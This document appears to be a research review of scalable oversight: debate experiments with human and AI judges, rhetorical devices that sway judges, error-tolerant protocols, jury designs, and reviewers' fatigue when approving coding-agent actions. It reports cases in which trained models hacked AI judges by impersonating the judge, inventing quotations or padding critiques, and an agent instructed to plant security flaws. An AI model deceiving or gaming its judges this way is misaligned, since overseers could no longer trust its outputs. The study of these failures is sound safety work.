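| Carro, false general belief | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |

In the headline result from Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges scored 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy. About half of that gap exists because consultancy made these judges worse. Debate improved both mainstream and skeptical judges by about seven points. For skeptical judges, the final gap between debate and consultancy was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

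After a debate, judges who had been wrong but unsure switched to the right answer 61.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for those who had been wrong and confident. Debate's clearer benefit was that mainstream judges were talked out of a right answer less often, in 8.6% of sessions compared with 22.9% with a single adviser.

In the main comparison by Carro and colleagues, accuracy among 92 people rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant increase. Nineteen people corrected a mistake and four abandoned a right answer. Among the 80 people in consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

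The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. The debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve, and the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be chance in groups this small. Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others, and their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points. Across the three debate groups, about 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 people correcting a wrong answer and 25 abandoning a right one. An imbalance that large is very unlikely to be chance, so the benefit looks real, but it is closer to ten points than to 16.

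The final accuracy is also low for a training signal. People who began with the false general belief improved most, but still chose the wrong specific statement more often than the right one. It is also unclear whether people learned anything that applied beyond the claim they had read about. When 89 people read a debate on one claim and then judged another claim on the same subject, they were right 58.4% of the time, which was not statistically distinguishable from guessing.

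The researchers wrote the claims themselves, and no subject experts checked them. At least one of the claims, that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, is arguable, but people who agreed with it counted as having a true general belief.

### Voting, discussion and AI judges

Carro and colleagues also examined how groups of people judge the same debate. After the experiment, they sorted 216 of the participants into 72 groups of three and counted each group's votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave confident judges more weight, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The gain from before to after the debate was significant with both methods, but after the debate, weighting by confidence got only two more groups right than a simple majority did.

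Voting improved accuracy about as much as would be expected from three independent judges. If each judge were right 58.6% of the time, the average for everyone who read a debate, the majority would be right 62.8% of the time. Groups in which most people had started with the true general belief were right 83.3% of the time, compared with only 41.7% for groups in which most had started with the false one.

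Discussion did not significantly improve accuracy. People who talked in small groups for three to ten minutes were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it, though their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, one person discussed the claim with two AI models that took opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not significant.

Debate helped AI judges much less than it helped people. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while three other large models hardly changed or changed too little to rule out chance. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Three small open-weight models also got worse, and one of them, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The paper suggests that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack.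 The larger models probably knew these facts already, so debate could help the false side more than the true one.

To imitate judges with mistaken opinions, the researchers told models to hold a false general belief. Debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told models both to keep their assigned view and to revise it if they heard good reasons. A model that didn't change its view may only have been following the first instruction.

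Panels of AI judges had trouble too. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of identical models, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, but these judges also had different assigned personalities, so either difference could explain the gain. Going from three judges to seven brought no reliable improvement.

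Rahman and colleagues had more success with AI judges. After debates, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, about as often as people. It was right 78.5% of the time when it took on a human participant's background and opinions and the debaters knew them. The two studies used different models, claims and debaters, so researchers have to check case by case whether an AI can stand in for a human judge.

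Carro and colleagues showed every debate in both orders and found that the small models' accuracy depended on which side's argument came first. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect.

### Giving one side an unfair advantage

The experiments so far measured how often debate leads judges to the truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how far a debater can move judges by means other than being right. Each of 369 judges read one debate about a detective story they had not seen. One side accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers of the story had found most suspicious. Both sides had to stick to facts from the story,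 and judges earned a small bonus for a correct verdict.

The researchers wrote an ordinary debate for each of four stories, then rewrote one side's later speeches to include one of four devices:

- anchoring, in which the debater keeps returning to the facts from its opening speech as the frame for everything else
- jargon, meaning legal or forensic terms that add no information
- fallacies, such as insisting that only two explanations are possible
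- extra length, with more words and one more supporting reason

They left the other side's speeches unchanged. They gave each device to the true side in half of the rewritten debates and to the false side in the other half.

Judges favoured whichever side had the device by an estimated 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Based on the published totals, judges identified the culprit about 60% of the time when the true side had the device and about 43% when the false side had it.

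No device had a significant effect by itself. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, but only about 75 people saw each device, and every confidence interval included zero. The evidence supports an effect only for a mixture of the four devices, so it doesn't show which one a protocol should guard against first.

The first speaker won 71% of verdicts in ordinary debates, where neither side had a device, 67% when the first speaker had one and 50% when the second speaker had one. On these figures the devices helped only the second speaker, whereas the estimate of 8.6 points is based on the assumption that they help both equally. The 71% comes from just 72 people and could be off by about ten points in either direction, so the difference between 67% and 50% is more reliable.

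The researchers also tested each rewritten debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict in favor of the side using the device and none changed the other way. The 8.6-point effect therefore comes from rhetoric that had already swayed an AI model, and ordinary jargon or padding might have a smaller effect. This selection is still partly useful for studying oversight, because training selects arguments in much the same way, and far more strongly.

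### Who speaks first

Liu and colleagues report an even larger effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the ordinary debates, the figures were 75% and 32%.

The design can't fully separate the effect of order from other influences, although the paper says it does. The true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the order never changed within a story, so comparing the two orders also means comparing two different pairs of stories. If the second pair was harder, accuracy would be lower there whatever the order.

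There is some evidence that order mattered anyway. People chose the first speaker 63% of the time in the pair where that speaker was right and 59% of the time in the pair where that speaker was wrong. This pattern could come from a preference for the first speaker or from a chance difference in how convincing the four opening cases were. The six AI models' verdicts give no sign that the second pair was harder. They were right in eight of 12 verdicts on the ordinary debates in that pair and five of 12 in the first, but 12 verdicts per pair is a small sample. Running each debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did, would have shown whether order mattered.

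### Judges who notice, and judges who feel sure

Noticing a device gave judges limited protection. After giving their verdict, 55% of people who had read a rewritten debate said they had noticed bias in it, compared with 49% of those who had read an ordinary one. Only 30% of the first group could say which side had the device. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest of the group. They were no more accurate, because the device was on the true side half of the time, and discounting it then counted against the right answer. Familiarity with the particular bias made no difference.

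Judges' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy in these debates. Those who rated their confidence six or seven out of seven were right less than half of the time. In other studies, more confident verdicts were more accurate. Khan and colleagues reached 94% accuracy by keeping only the 65% of verdicts in which judges were at least 75% confident. The same threshold raised accuracy from 61% to 74% among the human judges in Carro and colleagues' study. Confidence may track accuracy when the main difficulty is missing evidence, but not when a debater has made a weak case feel strong. The studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

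The evidence judges focused on may matter more. In one of the detective stories, a guest with pointed heels stole a diamond necklace and left marks in a thick carpet. The innocent suspect was a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets. Among judges who explained their verdicts, those who relied on physical evidence identified the thief in 29 of 34 cases, and the others in 4 of 16. One judge who got it wrong found the case against the colonel more persuasive because his pockets gave him a better opportunity. The speeches accusing the colonel were the longer ones. In another story, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest, so telling judges to look for it would not be a general remedy.

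### How debate can help judges and still be exploitable

Carro and colleagues and Liu and colleagues measured different things, so their results need not conflict. Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate, and found that the debate moved them towards the truth on average. Liu and colleagues compared debates in which one side had the device with debates in which the other side had it, and found that judges tended to favour the side with the device. They didn't ask judges what they thought beforehand, so their results don't show whether the debates helped.

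Anyone who looked only at average accuracy would have missed this lean and concluded that the devices were harmless. Judges in the detective study were right just over 51% of the time in both the ordinary debates and the rewritten ones, because the devices helped the true side as often as they hurt it. In a real debate, nobody divides the devices evenly between the sides, because each debater uses whatever wins.

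Liu and colleagues estimate that a device changes the log-odds of a verdict by 0.37. To gauge roughly how much the lean could matter, suppose the same shift applied in the other studies and only the false side used the device.

| Study | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy if only the false side had the device |
|---|---|---|
| Khan | 88% | 84% |
| Michael | 84% | 78% |
| Rahman | 70% | 62% |
| Carro | 58% | 49% |

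These figures are only an illustration, because the effect may not carry over from detective stories to other subjects. They suggest that debate has a margin of safety where the honest side can quote a text that settles the matter, and almost none where it can't. In the last row, a small lean is enough to make the false side win more often, and a system trained on those verdicts would learn to argue for falsehoods.

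If both debaters used the same rhetorical device equally well, its effects on the judge would cancel out. This is the main reason to expect debate to hold up better than training on a single adviser's answers. The reasoning holds for devices that are equally useful to both sides, such as jargon, but not for those that suit the false side better. For example, a debater with strong evidence has little use for a false choice between two explanations, and may struggle to refute one in a short speech.

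### What nobody in these studies tried

None of these experiments trained debaters on the verdicts of human judges. Khan and colleagues picked the best of 16 drafts using an AI's preferences. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters written instructions, and Liu and colleagues told theirs which devices to use. Wen and colleagues showed that training a single model for approval can raise people's error rate above 50%. In a debate, an opponent that points out the errors might prevent this, or the two debaters might learn to exploit the same weaknesses in the judge.

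Some researchers have trained debaters with AI judges. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to hack the judge. Human judges may have different weaknesses from AI judges, and a model trained to imitate them would add its own errors.

The judges in the experiments also had a different task from the judge in the proofs, who answers a single small question. They read or took part in the whole exchange and decided who was right overall, which gives rhetoric more chance to sway them. Researchers have yet to measure whether people judge the small questions better, and whether skilled debaters would steer them to the ones they get wrong. A useful test would train both debaters on human verdicts about questions with known answers and track whether judges'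 accuracy rises or falls as the debaters get better at winning.

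## Protocols and juries that allow for a mistaken judge

A debater trained to win has every reason to look for the questions that people get wrong. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, asks what a debate could still guarantee if people were wrong on a small share of questions and nobody knew which ones. His assumption has the form

share of questions drawn from μ that people answer wrongly ≤ ε

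where μ is a distribution of questions and ε is a small number such as 1%. It puts no limit on how wrong an answer can be or on how many people share the mistake.

### Letting the skeptic overwrite some answers

In Irving's protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob also gets to correct the judge:

1. Bob fixes a rule that marks the questions on which he rejects the human answer.
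2. The rule may mark at most a share ε of the questions in μ.
3. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob writes in any answer he likes.
4. The human answer stands on every other question.

An honest Bob uses this power to repair mistakes. If no judge ever notices a certain statistical error in research papers, Bob can mark the questions about those papers and supply the right answers, if they fit within his allowance. But a dishonest Bob can replace right answers with wrong ones, so Alice wins only if her argument holds up no matter which answers Bob overwrites. Irving concludes that, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on a share ε of the questions. People may already be wrong on a share ε, and Bob may corrupt another ε, so the argument for a true claim might have to survive wrong answers to 2ε of the questions.

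Bob's rule has to cover every question that could come up, so he can't write it all out. Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, as the rule. Cliff considers one question at a time and is reset after each, so his answer can't depend on how the debate is going. Checking that Cliff stays within his allowance takes no human time. If he rejects none of 300 questions drawn at random from μ, we can be 95% confident that he would reject fewer than 1% of questions drawn this way.

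But Cliff has to know which human answers to reject before Alice has made her argument, and Irving thinks this could be very hard. Letting Cliff decide during the debate might help, but questions in different branches of the argument can overlap, and Irving doesn't know how to divide the allowance among the branches.

### Which questions the error rate describes

Irving points out that μ could be the questions people ordinarily get or the ones that trained debaters end up asking. Suppose people get 100 of 10,000 ordinary questions wrong, an error rate of 1%. In the worst case, debaters learn to end every debate on one of those 100, and the judge is always wrong.

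If the designer measures Bob's allowance on the debaters' own questions, Bob can overwrite only one in 100 of them, so nearly all the errors remain. If the designer measures it on ordinary questions, Bob can overwrite all 100 errors, which protects the judge from a false claim. But Bob could also overwrite any other 100 answers, and so defeat a true claim that rests on 100 human judgments or fewer. It is fairly easy to believe that ε is small on ordinary questions, but a protocol that relies on this rejects many true claims. Requiring ε to be small on the debaters' questions would let more true claims through, but it assumes that people do well on questions chosen to mislead them.

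Designers can find out what questions the debaters ask by running the debaters, but they may not know the distribution of ordinary questions. In both cases, the share of questions that people get wrong is still an assumption.

### How anyone would know ε

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, asked Irving how experiments could establish ε when many important questions have no known answers to compare with. Irving offered two options. Sometimes a larger team with more expertise and time can give better answers, and comparing these with the ordinary answers gives some information about ε, if μ is known. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the protocol stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. Irving admits that the second method bases ε on competitiveness rather than safety.

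Neither option ensures that ε covers all the errors people make. A careful team will find the mistakes that come from haste or ignorance, but it may share the raters' deeper blind spots, so the comparison gives only a lower limit on ε, while the protocol needs an upper limit. Raising ε as far as useful work allows shows how much error the developers can guard against, which may be less than people actually make.

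Dai also asked which claims the protocol would still accept. He imagined replacing the human judge with a perfect source of answers about whether computer programs ever stop running. Only a tiny share of all programs is relevant to any particular one, so Bob could overwrite every relevant answer, and Alice would lose unless she could prove her claim without those answers. The same problem arises in a dispute about caffeine and learning if ε is measured over all ordinary questions, because questions about caffeine studies are a tiny fraction of them. This objection is the more damaging of the two, since a protocol that rejects nearly every claim is useless even if it is safe. Irving's reply did not address it.

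Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought a single error rate was too simple because people's mistakes also depend on their state and on whether someone is manipulating them.

### Spot checks in place of a second debater

Chen and colleagues use a similar assumption to do without Bob. They consider an AI that has carried out a long task involving many human judgments, such as writing a legal contract in which a person must approve each passage. They call the task ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of those judgments change.

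Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-AI method works for every computation that consults an oracle. If the result depends on every one of the oracle's answers being right, a person has to check them all.

Robustness makes spot checks enough. The AI lists the questions and the answers it says people would give, and the checker puts a random sample of k questions to real people. If the AI has falsified more than a share ε of the answers, the chance of catching at least one is more than

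1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

If ε is 1%, 459 human answers give a 99% chance of catching an AI that falsified that fraction of its answers, whether the task involved 10,000 judgments or ten million. If ε is 0.1%, the same chance requires about 4,600 human answers. An AI that falsified a smaller fraction than ε might escape detection, but by assumption those falsified answers would not have changed the result.

The AI could also cheat by listing the wrong questions. In most long tasks, later questions depend on earlier answers, so the checker can't immediately tell which questions should have come up. The protocol makes the AI commit at the start to a short code (a checksum) for each part of its list, which would expose most later changes. The AI then proves, one level at a time, that each sampled question follows from the answers before it. The number of human answers needed grows roughly as d/ε, where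 d is the number of levels, or as 1/ε if the proof only has to hold against an AI that can't break standard cryptography.

Here ε applies to the questions in the task being checked, so a low error rate on ordinary questions is again not enough. An AI that writes the contract can influence which passages people judge. If it fills the contract with clauses that people misread, the spot checks will confirm the misreadings.

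Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption, because people make mistakes and a result that one mistake could overturn would mean little. They suggest creating it through redundancy, by rewording questions or taking the majority answer from several people. Redundancy works well against scattered errors but poorly against an AI that chooses where to cheat. Suppose a conclusion needs all of 1,000 steps to be right, much as one bad clause can ruin a contract, and 25 people judge each step by majority vote. Changing 13 answers on a single step overturns the conclusion, so it tolerates only 12 changes among 25,000 answers, about 0.05%. A 99% chance of catching the lie would take more than 7,000 human answers, while asking one person about every step would take 1,000.

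### Limiting the size of errors instead of their number

Errors can also be frequent but small. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, study an AI agent whose possible actions several weaker evaluators score. The evaluators can be smaller AI models or anything else that produces a number. Each action a incurs a penalty for how far its scores differ from those of a cautious default action a₀, such as doing nothing:

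Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

where qᵢ is the score from evaluator i. The system takes the action with the highest value of U(a) − λ·Δ(a), where U is the agent's own estimate of how useful the action is and λ sets how cautious the system is.

If evaluator i's scores are off by at most σᵢ, its term in the penalty changes by at most 2σᵢ, because the error can enter through both a and a₀. If the σᵢ add up to σ, the whole penalty changes by at most 2σ.

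For example, if ten evaluators give scores between 0 and 1, each off by at most 0.05, then σ is 0.5 and the penalty is off by at most 1. A harmful action that should get a penalty of 3 might get only 2. If the agent rates that action 0.6 more useful than the default, λ has to be 0.3 to stop it, whereas 0.2 would be enough if the scores were exact. Once σ reaches 1.5, the penalty could fall to zero, and no value of λ would be enough.

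A limit on how often a judge errs (ε) allows a few completely wrong answers, while a limit on the size of the errors (σ) allows every score to be slightly wrong. People who fall for the Linda problem give a completely wrong answer, so a limit on ε could cover them if such questions are rare. Raters who score every long answer slightly too high are wrong nearly all the time, so only a limit on σ could cover them. Optimization can break either limit by making rare errors common or small errors large.

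Overman and Bayati's system works without knowing σ in advance. It raises λ after each harmful action and lowers it after each harmless one, which keeps the long-run rate of harm close to a chosen target. They tested it on 300 software tasks, with an agent secretly instructed to plant a security flaw in its most thorough patch about half the time. With a target of 5%, the system chose a flawed patch in 5.0% of tasks, compared with 55.0% without constraints. It solved 14.3% of the tasks, compared with 12.0% for always taking the minimal patch and 29.0% without constraints.

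The guarantee needs someone to report whether each action did harm. In this experiment, the researchers knew which patches contained a planted flaw. With real agents, the reports may come late, rarely, or from a fallible judge. The paper shows that the guarantee still holds when the reports have short delays and random noise. But if they consistently miss one kind of harm, λ will settle at a level that allows it. Overman and Bayati also say that controlling a long-run rate is a poor fit for rare catastrophes.

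### Judge hacking and the case for juries

Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, treats steering as the central weakness of debate. According to Carro and colleagues, his paper with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win when a debate narrows a claim over several rounds. In a Cambridge talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris proposed a partial remedy he called debate-by-jury, in which several people judge the debate. This helps if their errors are fairly unrelated but can make matters worse if they share a bias.

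The hope behind juries goes back to a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If each juror is right more often than wrong and their errors are independent, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. To see how a shared bias changes this, suppose that on most questions each juror is right 85% of the time, but that on some questions a common blind spot reduces this to 20%. Errors are otherwise independent. A majority of 11 jurors is right 99.7% of the time on the normal questions and 1.2% of the time on the others. If s is the share of questions that hit the blind spot, the jury's overall accuracy is

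0.997 · (1 − s) + 0.012 · s

| Share of questions that hit the blind spot | One juror | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 79% | 90% |
| 50% | 53% | 50% |
| 80% | 33% | 21% |

In a trial on ordinary questions, with s at 10%, the jury would look clearly successful. If training then taught debaters to steer 80% of debates to the blind spot, the jury would be much less accurate than a single juror. The two are equally accurate when s is about 44%.

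Choosing jurors who differ from one another helps more than adding similar ones. If six of the 11 jurors lack the blind spot and are right 85% of the time on all questions, the majority is right 69% of the time on questions that exploit the blind spot, compared with 1.2% when all 11 have it.

Juries also leave debaters fewer weaknesses to find. Suppose each juror is always wrong about a random 5% of questions and right about the rest. Among a million questions, 50,000 will fool any given juror, but only about six will fool a majority of 11. If another 1,000 questions fool everyone, they will fool a jury of any size. A debater needs only one such question, so the jury has to be judged by how hard these questions are to reach, and its average accuracy is a poor measure of that. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their jury results are averages over fixed claims, whereas Voudouris, Witte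 and Akata think the worst claim a debater could reach is crucial.

When AI jurors share a bias, adding more of them can bring little benefit. *SLMJury* (2026) tested panels of small language models on deciding whether an answer was correct. The best single model was right 89.55% of the time and the best panel of three 89.61%. Three models of that accuracy with unrelated errors would have reached about 97%, but the top models made mostly the same mistakes. The paper notes that picking models with different errors might help, but a designer would need to know which questions each one gets wrong. Letting the models debate did worse than relying on the strongest member of the group.

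The evidence put before a jury can be correlated too. Ten studies that use the same faulty dataset, for example, can mislead even a jury with no biases. One way to make a debate tolerate errors is to support each sub-claim with several pieces of evidence and go with the majority. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, examines the assumption that these pieces are independent, though its author warns that no specialist has checked the analysis. The inventors of prover-estimator debate had already said that questions to the oracle cannot verify this assumption.

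Voudouris, Witte and Akata leave open how to use jurors' confidence, how diverse a jury should be, whether jurors should deliberate, and whether to mix people with AI models. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, voting helped human judges and discussion added nothing, but nobody in those experiments was trying to exploit a bias the jurors shared.

### Replacing the person with an AI judge

Training needs far more verdicts than human juries could give, so developers can have an AI model judge the outputs and use its verdicts as the reward, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The judge usually has no answer key. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) argues that judging without one fails for a structural reason, because a model that sees a proposed answer doesn't reliably judge whether that answer is correct.

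*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured the effect with small models and school mathematics problems. The model in training got a higher reward when the judge was more confident that the answer was right. In one case, a judge with 7 billion parameters accepted a solution that was correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. The results below are for a model with half a billion parameters after 150 training steps.

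| Source of the reward | Correct answers before and after | Answers the judge accepted before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Answer key | 33% → 32% | none |

The answer key didn't detectably help this model either, so the short training could explain the flat result under the best judge. For a model three times as large, the key raised accuracy by 5.4 points, but no judge produced a detectable gain.

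Wang tested whether the damage depends on the judge's quality or on how far the judge is ahead of the model it judges. Better judges ended up less badly fooled. But in one comparison planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its model was fooled 3.5 times sooner, which contradicts the idea that the lead determines how quickly hacking happens. The study had only 12 pairings of model and judge, too few to separate the two explanations. Nearly all its judges were at least as large as the model in training, so it provides little evidence about a weak judge overseeing a strong AI.

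### Training the judge's helper

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used a weaker model to judge a stronger one. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In ordinary RLAIF, the model played Alice, who wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In debate, the model also played Bob, who criticized the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times, Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, and Bob received the rest. The model learned from both roles.

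Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and was doing so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Taking eight votes did not prevent this, because all eight came from the same model.

With Bob, the judge's verdicts kept matching the right answers for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when the answer key supplied the reward. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy staying near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so can't know when to stop training.

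Debate didn't make the debaters honest. The default instructions told Bob to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often conceded. By the end he rarely did, because his reward depended on Alice losing. He pointed out real gaps in her reasoning, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by taking away its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, Bob invented quotations and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply recovered most of the lost accuracy, though she too resorted to capital letters and accusations.

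In early trials, Bob learned to write at great length and won almost every debate, because the judge favored long critiques. The researchers stopped this by limiting him to 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless something restrains them. The limit also stops Bob from properly explaining a subtle error, which would matter more on harder subjects.

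Hacking happened faster when the judge compared two solutions, as raters do in RLHF, than when it saw only one. When the researchers used the answer key to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, the critic learned slowly, although the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate without training the debaters and, as Kenton and colleagues report, found that it helps only when the critic is better than the judge at recognizing correct answers. Even such a critic may fail to convince the judge of the truth.

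### Where people still come in

A scheme with an AI judge still depends on assumptions about people, but in other places. Developers usually train such models with human ratings, so some of the judge's weaknesses, perhaps including its bias toward length, may come from people. The AI judge in the safety argument by Buhl and colleagues would imitate people by design.

People also decide whether the training has worked. In the main runs of the DeepMind study, the debaters never learned from the answer key, but the researchers needed it to measure accuracy and show that answers got worse while the reward rose. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, say that much of what people want from AI is fuzzier than mathematics. For example, a coding agent should write code that is easy to maintain as well as able to pass tests. Kenton and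 colleagues say the most critical open question is whether their results carry over to tasks without checkable answers, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

A team that trained a coding agent this way would have no answer key for "easy to maintain", so it would have to ask programmers to review a sample of the AI judge's verdicts. Those programmers would miss any mistake they share with the judge.

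## People supervising AI agents at work: fatigue, rare faults and approval by habit

Programmers also supervise AI agents directly, while the agents edit files, run commands and send messages. An agent works in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out, reads the result and chooses again. A person can step in at three points:

- Approving each step means answering yes or no before an action happens.
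- Watching for exceptions means letting the agent run and interrupting it when something looks wrong.
- Reviewing finished work means checking the result, such as a pull request (a proposed change to shared code), before accepting it.

Approval can stop an irreversible action, but it constantly interrupts the person. Watching requires the person to notice trouble without being prompted. Review leaves the person free while the agent works, but it comes too late to stop an email the agent has already sent.

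Designers usually assume that the person gives the 900th action the same care as the first. If a share h of N actions is harmful and the reviewer catches a share c of those, the expected number that get through is

N · h · (1 − c)

This treats c as a fixed property of the reviewer, but research on attention suggests that c can fall as a session goes on and as h gets smaller.

### Ten harmful actions in a thousand

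Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of which are harmful, and the reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Reviewer who catches 90% | Reviewer who catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped | 9 | 6 |
| Harmful actions missed | 1 | 4 |
| Harmless actions stopped | about 50 | about 50 |
| Share of objections that are right | 15% | 11% |

A reviewer who slips from catching 90% of harmful actions to catching 60% would notice little difference. Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so most objections are mistaken at either rate. Over 1,000 actions, the reviewer would object about 56 times instead of 59, and the three extra misses might go unnoticed for months. Meanwhile, the false alarms give the reviewer a reason to stop objecting.

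### Long watches and rare targets

In a 1948 study, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer move around a dial in small steps and reporting the occasional double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

People also miss more faults when faults are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modeled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. If half the actions in a trial of an oversight scheme are harmful, reviewers could therefore catch a much larger share of them than they would at work, where harmful actions are rarer.

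Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the company's study of 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code, its coding agent. Partway through each session, one of the approval prompts showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

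The testers had no code of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also doesn't report whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, some of the decline could be because people who click quickly were more likely to reach a 50th prompt.

An AI classifier that judges each command blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six of the 116 that the classifier allowed, or about 5%. Having them review the commands it allowed would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run with fewer interruptions, so an independent replication would be valuable.

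### The dispute over decision fatigue

Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions tires people, so they put less thought into later ones and fall back on an easy default, which for an approval prompt is to approve. The best-known evidence is a 2011 study in which Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso examined 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges. The share of favorable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break.

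This interpretation depends on the order of cases being essentially random. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order wasn't random, because prisoners without lawyers, who win parole less often, tended to come last before a break. Andreas Glöckner later showed in simulations that judges who avoid starting a long case just before a break could produce much of the pattern, since favorable rulings take longer. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most critics argued the study had overestimated the effect.

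Andersson and colleagues ran their own large study, with predictions registered in advance, of nurses on a Swedish medical advice line who rate how urgently each caller needs care. At any given time, calls reach the nurses on duty essentially at random. Morning and afternoon shifts overlap, so the researchers could compare nurses near the end of a shift with others who had just started. They also compared calls before and after breaks.

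The researchers predicted that tired nurses would give their own most common rating more often and would rate cases as more urgent. Neither happened. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely under no effect as under the predicted effect. An earlier pilot with 203,100 judgments by 200 nurses had similar results.

Other studies do report decision fatigue. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, 13 of them on healthcare. One of the 23 analyzed 605,835 earnings forecasts and found that financial analysts became less accurate when they issued many in a day. But Andersson and colleagues point out that most research on decision fatigue uses existing records without a plan registered in advance, so researchers can choose among many measures of fatigue.

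The Swedish test is stronger evidence than a count of such studies, though it measured changes in the nurses' ratings, not their accuracy. Nurses also have to question each caller, which is more engaging than repeatedly clicking "approve". The evidence on long watches and rare targets is therefore a better reason to worry about approval prompts than the parole study.

### How often people approve

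Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. People could approve prompts at either rate without being careless, because a perfect reviewer in the example above would approve 99% of actions. Users reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans, but a plan gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does.

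The test with the dangerous command is more informative. If people approve 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, an approval should multiply the odds that a command is safe by only

0.97 / 0.864 ≈ 1.12

The approval raises the odds of safety only from 99 to 1 to about 111 to 1. This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different groups of people, but it suggests that such an approval provides almost no evidence of safety.

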